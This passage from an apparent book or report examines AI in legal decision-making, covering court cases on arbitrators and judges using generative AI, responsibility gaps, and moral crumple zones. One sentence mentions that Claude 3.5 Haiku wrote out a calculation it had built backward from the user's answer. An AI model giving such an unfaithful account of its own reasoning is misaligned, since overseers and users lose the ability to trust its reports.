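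Mystal (2026), in *What Happens When 'Your Honor' Is a Robot?*, begins with the injustice of human courts, especially toward Black Americans, but still opposes AI judges. He expects them to reproduce the racism in the material they learn from. He also objects that companies can secretly adjust a proprietary system and that nobody can challenge its reasoning on appeal. His article is an opinion piece, and his prediction that AI will be just as biased as human judges needs evidence for each system. His objection about secret control is stronger, because a company could still change a system after it passed every test for bias.

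The failings of human judges weaken their claim to authority more on some theories than on others. They matter a great deal for Raz, who requires an authority to improve on the parties' own efforts, and for anyone who bases legitimacy on fair procedure, since an asylum applicant whose fate depends on which judge she draws has had little more of a procedure than a coin toss. They matter less if authority comes from consent or equal standing. If the Miami court is unfair, the government has a strong reason to change how it decides asylum cases, and it may have a reason to consider using a model. But the judges' failings don't, on any theory, give the model authority to issue binding decisions by default.

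### Whether people accept machine judges

Sociologists often call a government legitimate if its people accept its right to rule. Surveys about robot judges measure this perceived legitimacy. Public acceptance doesn't give anyone the right to decide, just as widespread belief in divine right didn't give kings the right to rule. But it matters in practice because people are more likely to obey decisions they consider fair.

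The best-known experiments are in "Having Your Day in Robot Court" (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia. In two studies, members of the public read about legal proceedings led by a human or an AI judge. The proceedings also varied in whether the person affected had a hearing and how easy the decision was to interpret. All else equal, people thought human judges were fairer. But a hearing and an interpretable decision made AI proceedings seem fairer, and an AI proceeding with both seemed at least as fair as a human one with neither.

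The gap was related more to doubts about the accuracy and thoroughness of the AI's decision than to distinctively human qualities. If so, much of the resistance to machine judges rests on a factual belief that better evidence could change. The finding also suggests that people care about being heard and receiving reasons they can follow, which also matter in theories of fair procedure and public justification.

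People's trust in algorithmic judges also depends on the kind of case. In "Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms" (2023), Gizem Yalcin and colleagues reported two experiments with 1,822 participants in total and a pooled analysis of 3,039. People recognized that algorithms would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted human judges more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide. Trust in algorithms was especially low in emotionally complex cases. Technical complexity didn't have the same effect, so people might object less to a model deciding a dispute about change orders than a child custody case.

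These participants read about imaginary cases, and someone who has just lost $40,000 may react differently. A company could also use such studies to make an unfair system look fair, by adding a hearing that never affects the result and a clear letter that doesn't report what produced the result.

In "Fair Governance with Humans and Machines" (2023), Yoan Hermstrüwer and Pascal Langenbach asked people to rate the fairness of decisions in policing, school admissions and refugee placement. People gave the highest ratings to decisions that combined a machine's prediction with a high degree of human involvement, and the lowest to decisions made entirely by machine. They rated the researchers' description of that involvement and could not see whether the human would have changed anything.

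## How courts and institutions settle who made the decision

A court may have to find out whether a human really took part in a decision, unlike the people in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiments. If the contractor learned that the arbitrator had signed the model's draft without reading it, he could complain even if the draft was right. A lawyer would ask whether anyone made a decision, who made it, and whether that person had any right to hand the job over. Courts in Canada, Australia and Colombia have faced versions of these questions without having to decide whether a machine understands anything.

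### An award with invented precedents

*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a Quebec Superior Court case, involved a dispute like the contractor's. A company that ran a care home in Montreal claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from the public health authority for a period when it had beds available but no residents. Their contract gave the company 90 days to send written notice of a disagreement. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, but the association that represents care homes didn't send the notice until August 2024. An arbitrator from an agreed list of ten held a half-day hearing and dismissed the claim because the notice was late.

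The company and the association asked the court to annul the award. They argued that the arbitrator had got the law wrong, because Quebec's Civil Code forbids contracts from changing the time limits for lawsuits. They also argued that he had delegated part of the decision to generative AI and so had not followed the arbitration procedure.

Justice Martin Sheehan rejected the argument about error. Parties who choose arbitration give up the right to appeal, and a court asked to annul an award can't reconsider the merits. Even a surprising award with a weak legal basis stands. A mistake about a mandatory rule isn't grounds for annulment either, unless the result itself conflicts with fundamental principles of public policy. This result didn't, since Quebec's Court of Appeal had already enforced a clause that gave a building contractor 120 days to notify the owner of a claim.

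A real precedent supported something close to the arbitrator's conclusion, but he relied instead on three court decisions and an arbitral award that don't exist, and on an article that nobody could find. The court decisions' reference numbers led to unrelated cases. The award's reference resembled that of a real decision, but that decision applied a 30-day limit in Quebec's Labour Code, while the arbitrator had cited the award for a 30-day limit in a contract. He had no other authorities for his own legal reasoning.

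The health authority objected that no expert had shown that the arbitrator used AI. Sheehan replied that a civil case requires proof only on the balance of probabilities. From the invented citations, he inferred that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result. Sheehan annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. The company didn't win its money, and the health authority can presumably argue again that the notice was late.

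The inference is open to doubt because an arbitrator could decide a case himself and then ask a model for precedents to support his conclusion. The invented citations are good evidence that nobody checked them, but he could be that careless and still have made the decision himself.

### Why an arbitrator may not delegate

The rule against delegation, which long predates computers, requires someone given a power to decide to exercise it personally unless the source of the power allows otherwise. For arbitrators, Sheehan bases the rule partly on the parties' right to choose who decides their case. He also cites the need to keep public confidence in arbitration and the secrecy of deliberations, which bars arbitrators from discussing a pending case with outsiders so that the award expresses only their own opinion.

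His remaining argument concerns the duty to give reasons. Quebec's Court of Appeal had earlier upheld the annulment of an award that lacked the reasons the parties had agreed it would include. The court observed that judges often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to write reasons for it. Canada's Supreme Court has added that written reasons show the parties that someone considered their arguments and help them decide whether to challenge the result.

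A model's draft still gives the parties reasons to check, but it removes a test the writer would otherwise face. Judge Hutcheson had to write an opinion supporting each hunch, and some hunches presumably failed at that stage. An arbitrator who receives a fluent argument for his hunch never finds out whether he could have made one himself. This part of the case for the rule rests on judges' experience, not on experiments. An arbitrator might also get a similar benefit by trying hard to refute the draft.

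The Quebec Superior Court allows arbitrators to use research assistants, clerks and translators and to consult colleagues, provided that they remain responsible for the writing. Sheehan also distinguished a group of immigration cases in which officials had used Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays applicants' information. Canada's Federal Court had rejected challenges to those decisions because the evidence showed that an officer, not the software, had made them.

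Some of Sheehan's general remarks about AI are less convincing. For example, he writes that computer programs follow a programmed logic toward a predetermined result, which poorly describes a language model that can draft two different awards from the same file. But the rule against delegation doesn't depend on such remarks. He quotes Canadian Judicial Council guidelines that forbid judges to delegate a decision to a computer program, whatever its capabilities, so the ban would cover even a model that understood contracts better than any judge.

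### Would a flawless award have survived?

Lawyers disagree about what the ruling forbids. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, the court annulled the award because the arbitrator had impermissibly used generative AI to draft it. Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, a commentary on the case, takes the narrower view that the use of AI was not itself the issue. The judgment fits the narrower view better. Sheehan agrees with the health authority that Quebec law doesn't list the use of AI as a ground for annulment, and says an award isn't automatically annulled because the arbitrator used AI as a drafting tool or cited something wrongly.

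The ground for annulment was that the parties did not get the procedure they had agreed on, and the errors mattered mainly as evidence of this. An arbitrator who did all the work himself but misremembered several precedents would have made errors of law, but his award would ordinarily stand.

Suppose instead that a model writes an award with real citations and sound reasoning, and the arbitrator signs it unread. The losing party would probably never find out. If the arbitrator later admitted it, Sheehan's reasons against delegation would apply in full, because the parties chose a person who then didn't decide their case. But a breach of procedure must also be significant, and courts ask how much it affected the award. Sheehan thought the effect in the Quebec case was probably large, since a proper check of the citations might have led the arbitrator to change his mind. In this example the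 citations are real, so checking them would have changed nothing.

The losing party would then have to argue that the arbitrator might have reached a different conclusion if he had worked through the file. That is plausible when the question is close, such as whether an owner who paid for two oral orders gave up her right to insist on written ones, but much less so when the contract allows only one answer.

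The ruling leaves the question open, but there is a good argument for setting the award aside. To find out whether it was flawless, the court would have to examine the merits, which Quebec law forbids. Sheehan notes that this may differ in an appeal or in judicial review of an official's decision, where courts look for errors and might uphold a correct decision despite a breach of procedure. Correctness could therefore count for more when a tax official issues a decision without reading it than when an arbitrator does.

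### A letter that nobody had decided to send

Everyone in the Quebec case agreed that there was an award, but in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the judges disagreed about whether a decision existed.

Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about 1.16 million Australian dollars, of which roughly $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer entered details into a computer template, which generated a letter agreeing to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. The letter described this sum as a payout figure that included interest. The officer didn't read it before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later cancelled only a small part of the interest and sought the rest.

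All three judges thought the letter most naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt. But two of them held that nobody had decided to cancel the interest. In their view, such a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had concluded that Pintarich could have more time to pay, but he had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair but expected such mishaps to be rare.

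AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the majority took their test from Justice Finn's reasoning in an earlier immigration case. Everyone accepted that the tribunal member in that case had reached a conclusion, but he had signed his decision before new arguments arrived, and the court had to decide whether he could still change it.

Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought a test from such a different dispute was a poor guide. He would ask whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. An official who dictates a letter, gets back a wrong version and signs it without checking has made a decision, though not the one he intended. If the law held otherwise, an agency could disown its letters by pointing to what its staff were thinking. Kerr's test has limits, since a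 tax demand from a dog catcher would still not count as a decision.

Kerr also warned that the expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Australian agencies already used automated systems for many decisions. Some laws, including the one on registering business names, expressly let computer programs make decisions that count as the agency's own.

The tax official sent an ordinary form letter without reading it. No AI was involved, but an arbitrator can make the same mistake with a model's draft. By the majority's reasoning, an arbitrator who decided only that the draft looked good enough to sign would not have decided whether the owner waived the clause, just as the official who gave Pintarich more time had not reached a conclusion about his interest. However, the majority said their test might not suit every legal issue, and arbitration has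 its own rules.

Their test let the tax office avoid being bound by its own letter, although it sounds like a safeguard against thoughtless officials. Kerr's approach seems better because it protects people who rely on what an agency tells them. It would also count a rejection that nobody considered as a decision, which looks like a drawback. But a decision can be unlawful, and a court could set the rejection aside because nobody had considered the application.

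Neither side asked whether a model's calculations could be a mental process. Even if they could, that might not be enough, because the majority looked for a conclusion reached by someone with legal authority over the interest, and a thinking machine could lack that authority just as the dog catcher did.

### A judge who asked ChatGPT

The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) reviewed a Colombian judgment that openly quoted a chatbot. A mother had sued her autistic son's health insurer to make it waive his fees and pay for his transport to therapy. In January 2023, an appeal judge upheld a ruling in the boy's favor. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 questions and copied its answers into his judgment. The constitutional court considered whether the judge or the machine had made the decision, and whether the reasons might be hallucinations.

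The court concluded that the judge, not ChatGPT, had made the decision. In the judgment, he stated his position, set out the constitutional rules and a precedent with similar facts, and found that the fees were a barrier to the boy's care. He announced only afterward that he would consult ChatGPT. The court held that he had not violated the right to due process, though he had fallen short on transparency and responsibility. He had protected the family's privacy by entering no personal data.

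The order of the paragraphs in the judgment is weak evidence of the order in which the judge thought. He could have consulted ChatGPT first, found its answer persuasive and then written the judgment in the usual sequence, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out a calculation it had built backward from the user's answer. A dated record of his questions to the chatbot, along with his earlier drafts, would have been better evidence.

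The Quebec and Colombian judges both had to infer from a finished text who had made the decision. Invented citations exposed the arbitrator, and the Colombian judge disclosed what he had done. Someone who delegated a whole decision, checked the citations and did not disclose it would leave neither sign, so these methods work best when people are careless or disclose what they did.

The Corte Constitucional also set out twelve principles for courts, including verification, human control and a rule that AI must not replace human reasoning. It ordered the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, which administers the courts, to issue guidance on generative AI within four months and to send the ruling to every court in the country. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024) then produced a plain-language guide to the judgment. Such rules may do more than later litigation to settle who made a decision,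 because they can require judges to record what they asked the AI and when.

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where legislation authorizes it, or where the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

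An organization could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The European Court of Justice made this harder in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A woman who had been refused a loan asked for information about her score. The agency argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it in deciding whether to lend.

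Otherwise, the court reasoned, people could lose their protection because two companies were involved. The lender could explain its decision only by citing a score it hadn't calculated, and the agency could refuse to explain the score on the grounds that it hadn't made the decision.

The judgment suggests that a decision can fall under Article 22 even if a human signs it. If an official approves nearly every draft a model produces, the draft may itself count as the decision. It is unclear how far the reasoning extends, because a credit score is a single number from another company, whereas a draft comes with reasons that the official can check. European privacy regulators have advised that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result, but that doesn't settle how much of the file this person has to read.

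In another ruling in February 2025, about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people can ask for an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to their data. A complicated formula isn't enough. This comes closer to requiring a faithful explanation than most duties to give reasons do, because it covers how the system produced the result, not only what might justify it.

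In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. A company could then rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have made the same decision. The proposal can't change the law until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.

### An AI arbitrator by agreement

The Quebec award was set aside because the parties did not receive the procedure they had agreed to. The American Arbitration Association avoids that problem by telling the parties in advance about its AI arbitrator. It launched the system in November 2025 for construction disputes in which the parties are willing to rely on documents alone, after training it on more than 1,500 awards from earlier construction cases.

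If the contractor and the owner used it, the case would go through these steps:

1. Both sides agree to use the AI arbitrator. If the owner refuses, the case goes to an ordinary arbitration.
2. They submit their claims, arguments and documents.
3. The system summarizes each side's position and evidence.
4. The parties check the summary and correct anything it has missed or misunderstood.
5. The system analyzes the claims and drafts an award with reasons.
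6. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and signs it.

The parties' consent answers much of the objection about delegation, since nobody can complain of a breach merely because a machine wrote the first draft. The chance to correct the summary also improves on many human arbitrations, in which a party learns that the arbitrator overlooked something only by reading the award. If the summary left out the email in which the owner waived the clause, the contractor could point this out before anyone decided the case.

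But he corrects only the summary of the file, not the reasoning built on it. Even if the summary includes the email, the draft could still give it too little weight, and he depends on the human arbitrator to catch that.

The association says the arbitrator reviews, revises and signs the draft, but it has published little about how thorough the review must be. The arbitrator might have to read the contract and the invoices before opening the draft, or might only have to confirm that the draft makes sense. The parties agreed that a human would review and revise the draft, so an arbitrator who signed it unread would depart from the agreed procedure, as the Quebec arbitrator did. Without a published standard, though, a losing party would struggle to show that a review was too quick. The association could help by requiring arbitrators to briefly record which documents they opened and what they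 changed, and by publishing how often they reverse the draft's result.

At the launch, the association said it planned to extend the system during 2026 to other industries, other kinds of dispute and larger claims. That expansion would increase the need for a published standard, because a $40,000 change-order dispute often depends on one clause, while a large insurance claim may depend on hundreds of documents that no one can review in an afternoon.

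### Prescriptions without a doctor's signature

Utah is testing an arrangement that eventually removes the human reviewer. In January 2026, the state's Department of Commerce announced a one-year pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Patients answer questions about their condition and medication. The system sends the renewal to a pharmacy if it finds no problem, and passes uncertain cases to a doctor. The pilot operates under a program through which Utah can relax rules for companies testing AI.

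Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before patients receive the drugs. After that, the system can renew drugs in that class without a doctor approving each renewal.

A clean record over 250 cases would be reassuring about common mistakes but not about rare ones. A dangerous error that occurred once in 1,000 renewals would have a 78% chance of not appearing in the review. Doctronic itself has reported that its system's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, but choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different job from noticing that an old prescription has become unsafe.

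Utah's arrangement makes it fairly clear that the system decides. The state has approved it for this purpose, much as Australian law lets a program register business names, and once the initial review ends, nobody has to pretend that a doctor made each decision. Responsibility remains without a doctor's signature, since Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the system and holds it to a doctor's standard.

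A prescription renewal is also easier to delegate to an AI system than an arbitration award. The patient asked for the drug, a doctor originally prescribed it, and doubtful cases go back to a doctor, so the system acts alone mainly when it approves a request. An arbitrator can't refer every unwelcome decision to someone else, because every case has a losing party.

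## What it means to take responsibility for a model's output

People use the word "responsible" for someone who caused a harm, deserves blame for it, owes an explanation or owes compensation. If the system that renews prescriptions in Utah renews a drug that has become unsafe for a patient, the company's malpractice insurance can compensate her. But the insurer can't tell her why the system renewed the drug, and she would have no reason to blame the insurer.

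People are often responsible for something in one sense but not in another. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver caused the death but doesn't deserve blame. He still owes the parents an account of what happened, and his insurer may owe them money. A doctor who carelessly misreads a scan deserves blame even if the patient comes to no harm.

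The table applies the four senses to the contractor's case, on the assumption that the model's draft was wrong and an arbitrator signed it.

| | Language model | Developer | Arbitration association | Arbitrator who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused the award | Yes | Yes, indirectly | Yes, by adopting the model | Yes, by signing |
| Deserves blame | No, on most views | If it ignored or hid known faults | If it adopted the model carelessly or left no time for review | If the arbitrator was careless |
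| Owes an explanation | No | Of how it built and tested the model | Of why it uses the model and how it supervises it | Of why the contractor lost |
| Owes compensation | No, because it owns nothing | Possibly, under contract or product law | Rarely, because its rules usually exclude it | Rarely, because the law usually protects arbitrators |

A model can generate an explanation but can't be obligated to give one, so if the contractor received none, they would complain to the association or the arbitrator.

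An arbitrator who signs an award accepts only limited accountability for it. Many legal systems protect arbitrators from claims for damages so that losing parties can't intimidate them, and the American Arbitration Association's standard rules exclude such claims against both the arbitrator and the association. An arbitrator also usually doesn't have to discuss a case after issuing the award. When she takes responsibility for a model's draft, she mainly vouches for the written reasons and risks her reputation if they are bad.

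### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that for some harms caused by learning machines, it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible. Traditionally, the maker and the user of a machine divide responsibility according to who controlled what it did. If a man burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected it.

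Machines that learn don't fit this scheme. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Nobody in the building told the elevator to do this. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The argument runs:

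1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. For some of what a learning machine does, no maker or user has that knowledge and control.
3. So it is not just to hold any of them responsible for those outcomes.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). The programmer may have warned that the weapon could choose the wrong target, the commanding officer doesn't control its choice, and nobody can punish a machine that can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes armies shouldn't use such weapons. Matthias thinks it is unrealistic to give up learning machines and wants morality and law to deal with the gap in responsibility.

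Matthias's argument applies only partly to the model that drafted the award. He relies heavily on machines that keep learning while people use them, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so the association can test the same version that it uses. It still can't predict each award, but it can learn how often the model goes wrong. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge too quickly. He says that a statistic about how well most elevators run is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help assign responsibility. But people can deserve blame for running a known risk. If the association knew that the model got one waiver dispute in ten wrong and used it for waiver disputes anyway, it couldn't claim that the error was beyond its knowledge.

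Matthias also considers having a human expert verify each result and take responsibility for it, but dismisses the idea in a footnote. One of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas without a senior pathologist. He writes that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have an expert to control it. This reply is outdated because professionals now use language models to work faster in places with plenty of experts. But a similar problem remains. An arbitrator who has a model draft her award saves only the typing time unless she also reads or thinks less about the case, which makes her less able to vouch for the result.

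### Responsibility for choosing the system

An obvious reply to Matthias is that somebody decided to use the machine. A man who lets an aggressive dog run loose can't predict whom it will bite, but he is responsible because he let it out. Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility* and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. The contractor could complain to the developer that trained the model, the association that adopted it and the arbitrator who signed the draft, but each of them could refer him to the other two.

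*Closing the Responsibility Gap* proposes assigning responsibility mainly to people who controlled a precondition of the harm and expected to benefit personally. In the contractor's case, this would place more responsibility on the association, which chose the model and collects the fees, than on an arbitrator who earns a small flat fee for each award.

This reply shows that someone is nearly always responsible in some sense, but not that someone always deserves blame. If the association tested the model thoroughly, told the parties about its error rate and gave the arbitrator enough time, and the award was still wrong, perhaps nobody was at fault. This can happen without AI too. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician steering a Mars vehicle by radio loses it in a hole during a sandstorm, and Matthias accepts that nobody is to blame and society bears the cost. The contractor can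 accept that nobody is to blame, but he may still want compensation and an explanation from someone who owes it to him.

### Accepting responsibility by choice

In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior officer could close the responsibility gap by agreeing, as a condition of holding the command, to take the blame for whatever autonomous weapons did. Kiener objects that blame requires a fault. Agreeing to take the blame doesn't make an officer blameworthy if she did nothing wrong, just as an innocent man who volunteers to serve a thief's sentence doesn't become a thief. If she was at fault, she deserves blame whether or not she agreed to it.

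In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2012), David Enoch distinguishes being responsible from taking responsibility. He argues that people can, by an act of will, make themselves responsible for some things at the edges of their agency, such as a child's behavior, their country's actions or the unforeseen results of their own conduct. He thinks they sometimes have a duty to do this. Suppose a lorry driver kills a child, correctly tells the parents that he wasn't at fault and drives off. Most of us would think badly of him. Enoch can explain this reaction by saying that the driver ought to have taken responsibility for the death, even though he wouldn't have been responsible for it until he did.

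Kiener's (2025) book also starts from the lorry driver. It defends "strict moral answerability", a duty to answer for a harm regardless of fault. Kiener thinks people can choose to take on this duty, even after the harm, and supports this by comparing it to promising. A promise gives someone a new claim and the power to waive it. People harmed by a machine have a similar interest in being owed an explanation and perhaps an apology. Without that, others treat their loss like storm damage, as a matter for the insurance company. Only someone involved in making or using the machine can satisfy this interest, because an apology from a stranger would be pointless or insulting.

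Kiener recognizes that if answering for harms were left to individual choice, no one would answer for many of them. He proposes making answerability a condition of certain jobs. This is fairer than making blame a condition, because answering for a harm is a lighter burden and doesn't imply guilt. A rule that an arbitrator must sign every award works this way.

Taking responsibility, like making a promise, creates a duty but doesn't by itself supply the means to fulfill it. A man who promises to repay a loan doesn't thereby get the money, and an arbitrator who undertakes to explain an award doesn't thereby learn the reasons for it. *Responsibility beyond Control* allows that people can take responsibility for future events they don't control, but asks whether they can take on too much. An arbitrator who accepts a duty to explain 40 awards a day has almost certainly taken on too much.

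### Three arbitrators sign the same award

Suppose the owner had paid for two oral orders before refusing to pay for a third, and the model's draft rejects the contractor's claim anyway. Three arbitrators, Adler, Boyd and Cruz, each sign the draft. The contractor asks each arbitrator why the two earlier payments didn't count as a waiver of the clause requiring written orders.

Adler read the contract and the invoices before opening the draft. At first, she thought the payments might be a waiver. She changed her mind when she saw that both were for less than $500 and that the owner had written "just this once" on the second. The draft had mentioned neither fact, so she rewrote that part. She can explain all this to the contractor and tell him that a payment of $20,000 would have changed her decision. If he points out something she missed, she can recognize that her reasoning was wrong.

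Boyd read only the draft and found it plausible. He can repeat its reasons, but if the contractor asks whether larger payments would have mattered, he has to work out an answer on the spot. He is a competent lawyer, so his answer may be good, and it may show that the award was right. But he signed because nothing in the draft looked wrong to him, not because of that answer. He also can't say whether the draft left out anything important in the file.

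Cruz approved the award without reading it. She can explain why she trusts the system, perhaps by citing its results in the association's tests. This might persuade the contractor that he probably deserved to lose, but it gives him no reason based on his contract. If she reads the draft after he complains, she will learn its reasons as he did, by reading them.

If the award turns out to be wrong, Adler may have made an honest mistake in a close case and deserve no blame. Cruz deserves blame even if the award is right, because the parties were entitled to a review and she didn't give them one. Whether Boyd deserves blame depends on what the association asked him to do. Reading the draft carefully might be enough if he was asked to check that it makes sense, but not if he was asked to check it against the file.

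Suppose Cruz tells the contractor that she accepts all the blame. He now has someone to be angry with, and the association may stop giving her cases. But he still doesn't know why the payments didn't count, and he can't tell whether anyone considered them.

Accepting blame for a decision can substitute for understanding the reasons behind it when someone else in the organization understands them and can pass them on. Government ministers answer for thousands of decisions they never see, but they can order the officials who made a decision to explain it. Lord Carrington resigned as British foreign secretary in 1982 after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, and many people admired him for taking responsibility for a failure that wasn't wholly his. A defender of Cruz could compare her to a minister, but in her case nobody understands the reasons for the award. If she asks the model to explain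 it, she gets more text that may not match what produced the draft, and she would have to check that text too. A reviewer who takes responsibility therefore supplies what the model lacks in Adler's case but not in Cruz's, and in Boyd's only if he goes back and does the work.

A reviewer who expects blame might read more carefully and so become more like Adler. That is a reason to hold reviewers responsible, but the contractor would benefit from the careful reading rather than from the blame itself.

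The association could also change what it gives its reviewers. Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, recommends treating a model's output as one possible reading, which a person may adopt or contest, and showing it alongside its sources and other defensible readings. Boyd might receive the best argument for each side, with links to the documents, instead of one finished award. He would then have to choose, and could tell the contractor why he chose as he did. Razeghi holds that only people understand texts, because they interpret them from within a history and a tradition. Someone who rejects that view could still adopt his recommendation, since its purpose is to make clear who chose a reading and on what evidence. The recommendation wouldn't stop Boyd from choosing whichever argument was better written.

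### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. This protects the system and the people who designed and managed it.

Her main historical example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made the accident much worse, but they had acted on misleading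 instruments. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters, one of which clogged and set off the accident.

A person can be at fault and still take more than their share of the blame. Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticized Uber's weak safety practices. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

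A signature rule creates a moral crumple zone when it holds reviewers responsible for checks that their working conditions don't allow. If the association sends an arbitrator 40 drafts in an eight-hour day, she has 12 minutes for each, or less than five seconds a page for a 150-page file. When an award goes wrong, the association can say that a qualified arbitrator approved it. The same problem arises if she can't open the original documents, doesn't know the field, or stops receiving cases when she rejects too many drafts.

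The useful test of responsibility is whether a careful person in the same job could have caught the mistake. Cruz isn't a moral crumple zone if she had the whole file and a free afternoon to read it but didn't open it. The arbitrator with 12 minutes is closer to the operators at Three Mile Island, but she still deserves some blame if she could have refused to sign with little harm to herself.

### Whom courts have held responsible

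In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer for a chatbot's statement that no employee had approved. Jake Moffatt booked flights in November 2022 after his grandmother died. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. This contradicted another page on the site, and Air Canada refused the refund.

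A customer claimed $880 from Air Canada, which argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told him. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability regarding misinformation*, the British Columbia tribunal that heard his small claim took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the idea and treated the chatbot as part of the website. It saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another. According to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*, the tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it awarded him $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation.

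The ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, carries little weight as a precedent. In a message to other private law scholars, Hedley (2024) calls it a low-level decision that analyzes the problem rather superficially. The ruling also rests on a lack of reasonable care, so it does not settle whether a company is liable when it tests its chatbot carefully and the chatbot still misleads someone. But it shows that a customer can recover money without identifying a person who was to blame for the misleading sentence.

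Courts hold lawyers responsible for machine-written work they sign, because a lawyer's signature is a personal assurance that she has checked the document. In June 2025, the High Court of England and Wales referred a solicitor to his regulator after he relied on 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that didn't exist. His client had done the research, partly with AI tools, and the solicitor hadn't verified it. The court also warned that lawyers who put false material before a court could face contempt proceedings.

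In *Johnson v. Dunn* the following month, a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case for citations that ChatGPT had invented, though only one of them had used it. The judge didn't sanction their law firm, which she found had made reasonable efforts to prevent this. She held individuals responsible rather than their institution, the reverse of what happened to Air Canada.

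None of these lawyers was a moral crumple zone, since anyone with access to a legal database can check in a few minutes whether a case exists. They were sanctioned for skipping that check. They could have avoided sanctions without understanding every argument in the documents, so someone in Boyd's position who confirmed the citations would probably have avoided them too.

Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told a senator that members of their staff had used generative AI and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. The law protects judges from paying damages for bad rulings, so they took responsibility by correcting the rulings and explaining publicly what had happened. In the Quebec arbitration, the court annulled the award, but its judgment didn't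 order the arbitrator to compensate anyone.

### Whether it is enough for the institution to pay

If Air Canada can be liable for a chatbot that no employee supervised, an arbitration association could offer to drop human reviewers and pay for the model's mistakes. Suppose it decides 1,000 claims a year worth $40,000 each, and 5% of the awards are wrong. Full compensation for the 50 wrong awards would cost $2 million, while a proper human review of every case, at $3,000 each, would cost $3 million. The association would save $1 million by paying for the errors, even if human reviewers would have caught all of them.

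The parties might welcome this too, since the savings could lower their fees and nobody would lose money because of a wrong award. But the scheme works only if people can find out which awards are wrong. If only 10 of the 50 victims could prove that their awards were wrong, the association would pay $400,000 and the other 40 would bear their own losses. Proving it would require someone to work through the contract and the invoices and decide the case again. If a human arbitrator does this, the scheme still relies on human judgment, but only after a complaint. If the same model does it, it may repeat its error.

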